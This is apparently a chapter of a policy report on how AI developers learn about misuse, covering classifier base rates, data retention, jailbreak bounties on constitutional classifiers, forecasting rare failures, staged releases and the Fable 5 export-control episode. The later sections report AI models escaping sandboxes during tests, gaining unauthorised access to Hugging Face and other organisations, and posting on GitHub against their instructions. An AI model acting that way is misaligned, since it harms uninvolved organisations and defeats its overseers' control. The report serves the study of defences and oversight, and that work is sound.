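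For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a flagged request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry can go to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions (Forrester, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, 2026). It also said it had tuned the safeguard conservatively, so some of those requests would be harmless. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a model that can find serious software flaws, but it mostly affects security professionals, because their questions most resemble an attacker's.

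### Nine cases among ten thousand flags

More severe misuse tends to be rarer, which makes it harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 10 of them are serious misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of the serious cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 9 real cases and about 10,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers who read 1,000 of those flags, chosen at random, will find about one real case. At five minutes per flag, that review takes about ten people a full day.

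Suppose the service also has 10,000 spam conversations a day, and a spam classifier makes errors at the same rates. It flags 9,000 spam conversations and, again, about 10,000 harmless ones. In a day, the reviewers looking for serious misuse find one example, while those who read 1,000 of the spam flags find more than 470, which is plenty for retraining.

Live traffic therefore provides many examples of common misuse but few of severe misuse. Even the hateful threats that Markov and colleagues struggled to find would number about 1,700 in 10 million prompts, or 170 times the ten serious cases in this example. Active learning helps find rare categories, but it depends on a classifier that can already recognise them to some degree. Serious cases that the classifier misses never reach a reviewer, and a random sample of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 1% chance of including even one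 of the day's ten.

Developers can improve on these odds. If a second check passed on 90% of the real cases but only 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would have about 108 flags to read, 8 of them real. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a vaccine researcher's question that sets off one classifier will probably set off the other too. Reviewers can also follow a single good lead, as Anthropic did when one blocked request about the chikungunya virus led it to a whole platform. A rare case can be very useful to investigators even when it adds only one example to the training data.

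### Keeping the conversations

A classifier can check each request as it arrives, without storing it. Grouping, review and labelling need stored conversations, but many business customers had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider deletes their prompts and the model's answers after processing them.

Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models when it launched Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those from customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works, and that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. Employees cannot read the stored conversations by default.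 A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

Anthropic can keep conversations longer than thirty days if its systems flag them or the law requires it. Under its general policy in late 2025, it kept flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

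The burden falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers who wanted these models could not opt out. Banks, hospitals and law firms may have duties to their own clients that prevent them from leaving records with another company. Summaries do not fully solve the problem, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how private information can leak from summaries like those Clio produces.

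In August 2026, OpenAI offered businesses an alternative, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps conversations on the customer's machines, or encrypted on OpenAI's with keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across the conversations. If the checks find misuse, OpenAI learns its type and severity but sees the conversation only if the customer chooses to share it.

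Anthropic softened its retention rule after many customers, especially in regulated industries, said they had difficulty using models that required retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers keep the conversations in their own cloud accounts. Automated checks still search for misuse over time, but the flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. In November 2026, 30-day retention was still the default, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed the new Fable 5.2 among the models it applied to. Eligible companies could use the Fable models without retention until the new system was ready for them.

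These arrangements protect privacy but limit what a company can learn from the misuse it stops. OpenAI can suspend an account when it receives a warning about cyber misuse, but its staff cannot see what the attacker tried, so they cannot revise a rule to cover it or label it for the next classifier. Anthropic's arrangement relies on the customer to investigate, which makes more sense when someone has stolen the customer's API keys than when the customer is misusing the model. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic. Little information may be lost if most severe misuse comes through accounts outside these arrangements, though the French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties used only stolen keys.

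### Reviewers, and other companies

Keeping the data achieves little without enough people to act on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that monitoring mainly detects and escalates problems, and reduces risk only if it leads to timely action, such as a human review or a restriction on access. Reviewers of severe misuse also need unusual expertise. Many people can recognise spam, but far fewer can tell whether a proposed change to a virus is routine vaccine research. Outsiders can seldom judge whether a company has enough qualified reviewers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, and that evidence of how well safeguards work in real use is limited.

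No company sees all of the misuse, since the dating-app studio and the biology platform both used other models alongside Claude. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may miss misuse spread across requests to different models. If the companies pooled their misuse data, they could piece together more of these cases.

Developers do share some information, as Anthropic did with its findings about the dating-app studio. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. According to its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), members have committed to sharing measures that prevent misuse. But a company can share a safeguard without sharing the misuse data behind it, and developers have said little publicly about whether they regularly exchange such data.

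AI companies have reasons not to share the misuse data they collect. Tamkin and colleagues mention that competitors could learn about a company's customers from its usage data. OpenAI cited privacy and legal reasons for not publishing the production samples on which it tested its moderation classifier, and instead released a dataset from public and synthetic sources. A collection of working jailbreaks would also be valuable to anyone who stole it.

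The results from Peng and colleagues suggest that companies could share less data. If one example of a jailbreak is enough to train a useful defence, a company could remove everything that identifies the user, replace the harmful request with a different one and send only that example to its competitors. This would work for jailbreaks because they depend on wording, but it would help much less with a fraud like the dating apps, where the evidence is spread across thousands of conversations and the payments behind them.

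### When nobody runs the service

Using observed misuse to improve safeguards in this way requires the developer to run the model. Once the developer has published the weights, it has no logs to learn from and cannot install an improved classifier on other people's copies. For this reason, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) calls deployment controls static.

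The techniques work on open-weight models. Two of the three models that Peng and colleagues defended, Llama 3 and Mistral, are open-weight. A company that hosts Llama for its customers could keep logs and retrain a classifier much as OpenAI does, but anyone who wants to avoid the classifier can download Llama and run it without one.

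## How far can sandboxed red-teaming stand in for real attackers?

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to get its safeguards right before release. A developer that hosts its model but worries about biological weapons faces nearly the same problem, because live traffic contains very few serious cases and a single successful attack could be a disaster. Both need a way to learn about attackers without exposing the public to them.

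Anthropic has the strongest evidence that sandboxed red-teaming can stand in for real attackers. It trained classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then paid outsiders to attack the classifiers. It did this before any known catastrophe involving such help, and without collecting examples from people trying to build weapons.

### Classifiers trained on invented misuse

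*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model that has not been trained to refuse then writes questions and answers on both kinds of subject. Software rewords and translates them, and another model invents attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from all this material and from harmless conversations that Anthropic collected from contractors. If a new danger emerges, the researchers can add it to the list and generate new examples the same day.

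Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and gave them ten forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards provided.

The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. One report seemed to succeed at first, but it depended on an error in how Anthropic had installed the classifier. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed that error.

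Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a person without scientific training would need many correct answers in a row to make a weapon. In an illustrative calculation, they give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on what their most successful tester achieved. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. An attacker who could fill the gaps from textbooks would do better.

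The prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable in a product. Anthropic then built an improved version against chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. In automated tests, this version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the 183 testers had attacked the prototype, so their failure is weak evidence about the version that was practical to use.

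In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a more usable version online, which had to let through far more harmless requests than the version paid testers had attacked. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Because the two systems differed, this result does not show that the public found in days what paid testers had missed in months.

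### A successor, and the experts outside the bounty

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported bounty results for four systems. The "last generation" system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with its request. The two-stage system saves money by screening everything with a cheap classifier and using a better one only on what the first flags. The production version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

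Testers now had eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
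| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Anthropic measured refusals by running the classifier on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. The system refuses so few requests that most users would never notice it, and it is cheap enough to use widely.

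But the improvement in robustness is uncertain. Testers found about a quarter as many vulnerabilities per attempt in the production version as in the previous generation. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests, and the classifiers protected different Claude models.

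Bounty testers made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak but, according to a footnote in the same paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have made the system look safer than it was.

Other tests suggest that good safeguards slow attacks but don't rule them out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. In a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, which are models that can use tools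 and act for a user. More than 60,000 attacks, or about 3%, got an agent to break its rules.

Anthropic's success doesn't show that a developer could do without public use altogether. The model that invented attacks for the training data worked from descriptions of known jailbreaks, and users of earlier public models had devised some of the most famous ones. Anthropic also needed real traffic to measure how many harmless requests its classifiers would refuse. But it didn't have to release the dangerous capability unprotected first to see who would abuse it.

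The bounty also relied on Anthropic's choice of forbidden questions. Testers could show whether the classifiers enforced the rules, but not whether the rules suited the people who would use the model. Anthropic would not have learned from more hours of attack on the same ten questions that it should expect professionals, such as the two toxin researchers, as well as novices.

### What a clean test proves

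If every attack has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still plausible when all *n* attacks fail. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If none of 10,000 trial attacks succeeds, a developer can be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of similar attacks would. Once the model is in wide use, that limit would still allow up to 30,000 expected successes in 100 million similar attacks. To lower the limit to one expected success, the developer would need 300 million trials without a success, three times the number of attacks.

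A tester who sends a thousand variations on one bad idea has not run a thousand independent trials, so it makes more sense to count people than attempts when estimating whether anybody will find a universal jailbreak. None of the roughly 183 active testers in Anthropic's first bounty found one, so the upper limit on the success rate is 3/183, or about 1.6%. Among 10,000 equally skilled and determined attackers, as many as 160 might succeed, and any of them could post the method online.

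Once other attackers learn of a method that works, they copy it instead of sending requests like those in the test. A method that nobody tried during testing might succeed nearly every time. The formula does not limit how often such a method succeeds, because it applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the test attacks. A developer can widen that pool but cannot include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

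### Forecasting failures that a test did not produce

The 3/*n* rule considers only whether each trial failed. Some failed attacks come much closer to succeeding than others, and a developer can measure how close they came. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might get 9,999 refusals and then a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt's chance of producing the harmful answer its elicitation probability. The paper uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a large deployment.

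In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Someone who tried each of those 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But if the same trend continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would get a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

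To find the trend, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

score of the riskiest prompt among *n* ≈ *c* + *d* × log *n*

The researchers estimate *c* and *d* from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of prompts they expect after release, and convert the result back into a probability. In the example, each tenfold increase in prompts raises the score by about 0.4.

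The same measurements help with another risk that ordinary tests miss. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A developer who looks for a prompt that works reliably would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Measuring the chance that a model gives any useful answer takes a lot of computation, so in most experiments they calculated the chance that it produces one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, the forecast came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the models and test sizes, it did so 72% of the time.

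A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 would count as correct if the true figure were anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000. But the method tended to err on the side of caution. It underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used all the scores instead of only the highest.

In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for key information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, because attackers will share a prompt that works most of the time.

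The largest deployment in these experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the test, while large services handle billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but checking it at that scale would cost too much. A greater difficulty is that the test and deployment prompts came from the same source. The simulated attackers did not learn from refusals or change their approach. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small beta test, which would make them more realistic but would require the developer to give real users access first, though perhaps only a few thousand of them.

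The method could therefore reduce how much public exposure a developer needs. During a limited release, the developer could also use the elicitation probabilities of real requests as they arrive to track how close the model is coming to a serious failure, and close access before one occurs. The method does not help with attacks unlike any in the sample.

### What a single prompt leaves out

Many safety tests check whether a model refuses each question on a fixed list. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) discusses the weaknesses of such tests. A model that handles the first message well may comply by the fifth. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company: "Humans extract harmful information from a model through gradual escalation."

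In one of Anthropic's examples, described in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, a user says that a recently widowed relative would like to meet a financially secure partner, then asks a series of questions that each seem harmless. Only the whole conversation reveals a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user, so that each message responds to what the tested model has just said. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

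Counting refusals can also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail to help people who need it. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants tests to measure both how often a model refuses legitimate requests and how often it helps with harmful ones. It also warns that a model may have seen the test questions during training, and that AI judges make mistakes. A judge may call an answer safe because it includes a warning, even though it still contains harmful instructions.

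Simulated conversations should catch many failures that single prompts miss, including some from the dating-app fraud, where Claude stayed in character with users in acute distress. They would not have revealed the fraud itself, because no single conversation showed it. To find the fraud, a tester would have had to think of the whole business and then build it.

### What different attackers can teach

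Developers have several substitutes for real users, and each lacks something different. One is a decoy, a fake system that its owners leave open to attack so they can watch intruders.

| Who attacks | Motive | Persistence | Variety | Access to real targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired testers | Pay and reputation | Until the contract ends | Few people, often highly skilled | Only with the owner's consent |
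| Prize competitors | Prizes and status | Until they win or the event closes | Many people, but the same assigned goals | Normally none |
| Automated attackers | None of their own | As long as somebody pays for computing | Many versions of mostly known methods | None, if the sandbox holds |
| Intruders at a decoy | Real criminal aims | Until they lose interest or spot the decoy | Whoever happens to find it | None, though they think otherwise |
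| Real users | Profit, ideology, curiosity and much else | Sometimes months, with new accounts after bans | The widest, including uses nobody foresaw | Yes |

Motive affects what testers look for. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful testers mainly exploited how the grader awarded points, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. Testers were paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unrestricted one, so they had no reason to go further. A person trying to make a weapon gains nothing by fooling a grader and would keep going until the instructions worked.

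In other respects, the testers had an easier task than real attackers. Anthropic described the system's design to them and told them which of their answers had passed, so they could revise their attacks. A real attacker without scientific training might not know whether an answer was correct. The bounty's results may therefore overstate what some attackers could do and understate what others could, so no single adjustment would correct them.

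Bounties can attract skilled testers more easily than they can reproduce a real attacker's persistence. A bounty tester has no reason to act like the operator of the covert biology platform, who came back after a ban and sent some questions to other models. The tester has to get an answer from one particular model, so giving up on it and turning to another counts as a failure, even if the other model answers.

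Automated attackers can make more attempts than any group of people, but they are less inventive, because developers usually give them descriptions of known attacks to start from. More attempts can sometimes make up for less ingenuity. Jones and colleagues compared an expensive model that wrote better attacks with a cheap one that could write 10 to 100 times as many for the same money. Neither was always the better choice. The researchers' forecasts of which would be better were right 63% of the time, rising to 79% when the difference between the two was large.

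The experts who broke the two-stage classifier combined human ideas with automated tools. Serious attackers can do the same, so a developer that tests against human and automated attacks separately may underestimate them. Developers can test the two together without a public release or real victims.

A decoy can attract people with real motives while keeping them away from real victims. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran one on the internet for about three months, using hidden instructions and response times to tell AI agents from other intruders. It recorded more than 8 million hacking attempts, of which only eight appeared to come from AI agents. The trial ended before most of the AI-run attacks of 2026, so a decoy might catch many more AI agents now.

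Decoys, like investigations of break-ins, can record attacks no matter which model the intruder uses, but they capture only what reaches the target. A decoy's owner can learn how an AI agent moves through a network and use that to improve network defences. But the owner may never see what the agent's operator asked for or how the operator got past the model's safeguards, and the model's developer needs those requests to retrain a classifier.

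Monitoring real use can reveal misuse that a company's other methods miss. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has Claude judge the safety of a conversation immediately after each reply. On Claude Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rates as potentially harmful and 94% of those it rates as most urgent, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues say that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

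Anthropic could measure those percentages on stored conversations, but it could not have asked a red team to imitate the newly discovered misuse because it did not yet know about it. Exposing unknown misuse is the clearest advantage that real users have over every substitute. The developer must still detect that misuse, however, and in this case it had presumably gone on for some time before the new method found it.

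### When a test reaches someone else's systems

Closed testing can put outsiders at risk, even though it appears to confine the risk to the developer. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while it was testing their ability to exploit vulnerable software.

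According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure the full risk. They compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research systems as well as Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Booth says the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

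Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests only after another company's accident prompted it to. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, and it urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. According to Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, Meta reported a similar incident, and the cases involved testing by the security firm Irregular.

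None of the affected organisations had agreed to take part in a test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face incident to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't on board (Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*). Withholding a model therefore doesn't guarantee that outsiders will be safe. Testing may still be less dangerous than release, because a developer can stop a test and identify everything its own models did, but may never find some of the people who misuse a public service.

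The incidents made testing slower and more expensive. OpenAI halted work in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, then allowed it to resume case by case. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. In August, OpenAI wrote that making its research environments more secure had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

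Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access, and it now monitors in real time the web-search tests that still need it. According to Ryan's account of the November paper, such tests are risky because developers often switch off the usual safeguards to see what a model would do without them. Leaving the safeguards on would teach developers less about how much harm the model could cause if they failed.

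Longer tests may be riskier too. Also in July, OpenAI paused internal use of an experimental model that could work by itself for long periods. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes an OpenAI statement that earlier models had stopped at the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. The model once posted publicly on the software-sharing site GitHub, although its instructions allowed it to communicate only through Slack, a workplace chat service. The sandbox had contained several earlier generations of models, but that gave OpenAI little indication of how this one would behave. OpenAI resumed limited use after fixing the weaknesses and said it would test models over longer periods in future.

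Developers can at least study sandbox escapes with a second barrier in place. In November, Anthropic announced a test called Siren, which gives an AI agent a routine task in a deliberately weak sandbox and leaves something useful just outside. An agent that gets out is still inside a second sandbox, which has no connection to the real world. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), the company ran more than 1,700 scenarios. Recent Claude models looked or reached outside the first sandbox in 21% to 32% of cases, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

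Even 2% is a lot for a laboratory that runs thousands of tests a day. In November 2026, OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now combines sandboxes with training that makes models less likely to try to escape, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and continuous monitoring. It also keeps models off the live internet during training. These precautions protect bystanders, but they make a closed test less like a real attack, in which the intruder can explore live networks and deceive people.

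## Can safeguards be tried in public on a weaker or restricted model first?

A staged release falls between a sandbox and full public access. The developer can offer a weaker version, admit fewer users, or block the system's riskiest functions. If a safeguard fails at this stage, it should do little damage, and the developer can repair the safeguard before expanding the release. The approach depends on the limited release failing in much the same ways as the full one would.

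### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, measured in parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger versions tended to write more coherent text, so OpenAI wanted to use what it learned from the smaller ones when deciding about the rest.

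Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four research groups private access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's fake news, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further on a specialised subject.

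In Cornell's tests, readers found hand-picked fake articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found those from the two largest versions credible around 75% of the time, close to the rate for real New York Times articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the two largest versions differed less from each other than the 355-million and 774-million versions did. If that is right, propagandists gained little from the largest version, released in November, that they could not already get from the 774-million version released in August.

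OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation or for organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had subsided by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement. They found no large-scale misuse and only a few explicit plans for it. Since OpenAI had published the weights, it had no user requests to examine, and the researchers acknowledge that forum monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

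The nine-month delay helped OpenAI learn mainly by giving its partners time to work. They needed access to the larger versions, but OpenAI could provide it without publishing them. From public use of the small versions, OpenAI learned about many helpful applications, such as tools that complete programmers' code, but very little about misuse. That may be because GPT-2 was hard to misuse profitably. It still needed close human supervision to write convincing messages reliably, and Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy-to-use interface could make misuse possible for unskilled people. OpenAI opened an API for GPT-3 the next year, and people used it to produce the medical spam that OpenAI had not prepared for.

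OpenAI also could not have extended the delay much further, because other researchers were replicating GPT-2, and a group that included students at Brown University published a similar model. Mowshowitz defends the staged release as a way to test whether GPT-2 was dangerous while "still being able to turn the damn thing off". However, OpenAI could not have turned off the copies people had already downloaded, only refused to publish the next size.

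### Opus 4.7 as a trial run

Anthropic tried a staged release in 2026 with models that it hosted itself. In early April it limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders and said it would test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first. On 16 April it released one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. During training, Anthropic had experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities specifically. The new safeguards blocked requests that seemed to involve prohibited or high-risk hacking, and security professionals with legitimate needs could apply to a verification programme. Anthropic wrote that lessons from real use would help it work towards a broad release of models in Mythos Preview's class.

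This is about as careful as learning from public release can be. Anyone who got past the safeguards would reach a model whose hacking skills Anthropic had tried to limit. Anthropic could study the attempt in its logs and update the classifiers for all users at once.

But Anthropic does not appear to have published what it learned from the trial. It released the much stronger Claude Fable 5 only 54 days later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes how the company trained the new cyber classifiers. It started with a set of exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts by itself. The card does not give the source of the original exchanges, so outsiders cannot tell whether any came from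 Opus 4.7's users.

Anthropic's choices at the June launch suggest it was still unsure where to draw the line between harmful and harmless requests. It gave the classifiers a much larger "safety margin" than in any earlier launch, so they blocked many more requests that were probably harmless. The system card says the company put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and would improve precision later. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) it expected to correct some wrongly blocked requests after launch. Two months of traffic from Opus 4.7 should have included many harmless security questions, which a developer needs to draw a narrower line. But Anthropic may have had good data and still wanted a wider margin for a more dangerous model.

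### A strong model with some functions blocked

Fable 5's release was limited in a different way. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, so the public was using Anthropic's most capable model, restricted by classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

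Anthropic modelled the cyber safeguard on the two-stage classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues had tested, with a probe screening all traffic. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the app shows the user which model answered. Other companies' programs, which use Fable 5 through the API, receive a refusal with a reason unless their developers have set up a weaker model to answer instead.

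Anthropic tried the classifiers on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The tested model receives a vulnerable version of the software and tries to write a working attack. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does. The test supports this conclusion for people who don't try to hide what they are doing, though 27 turns may be enough to complete some of the early work on an attack.

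Anthropic had also tested the safeguards against disguised requests. In the month before launch, it doubled the staff working on the safeguards. According to Quartz (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the models, and none found a universal jailbreak.

However, the stakes of a bypass were higher with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.7, where it gave access only to Opus 4.7's own abilities. Someone who got fully past Fable 5's classifiers would have had the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

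### Nineteen days offline

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Amazon raised this with senior US officials on 11 June, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon what it thought of the model. Amazon would not discuss the details.

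On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the final hours. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Fortune heard a different account from someone who knew Anthropic's side of the dispute: the order came without warning, gave the company an hour and a half to take the model down, and was the first it had heard of a national security threat. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same bypass, but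 it is unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations and that it blocks its products in China.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

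The government has said little in public about how dangerous it thought the bypass was. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that Anthropic has agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Lutnick later wrote on social media that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials may therefore have been worried about this whole generation of models, and the Amazon report may have prompted them to act on one of them.

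### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and nothing like a universal jailbreak. As evidence, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities when tested. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model.

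This comparison is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not especially dangerous, although Anthropic ran it itself. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced. An official who reads about a new bypass sees a few example outputs and has to guess what a determined attacker could get with the same method. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but establishing this took time, and the government decided within about a day.

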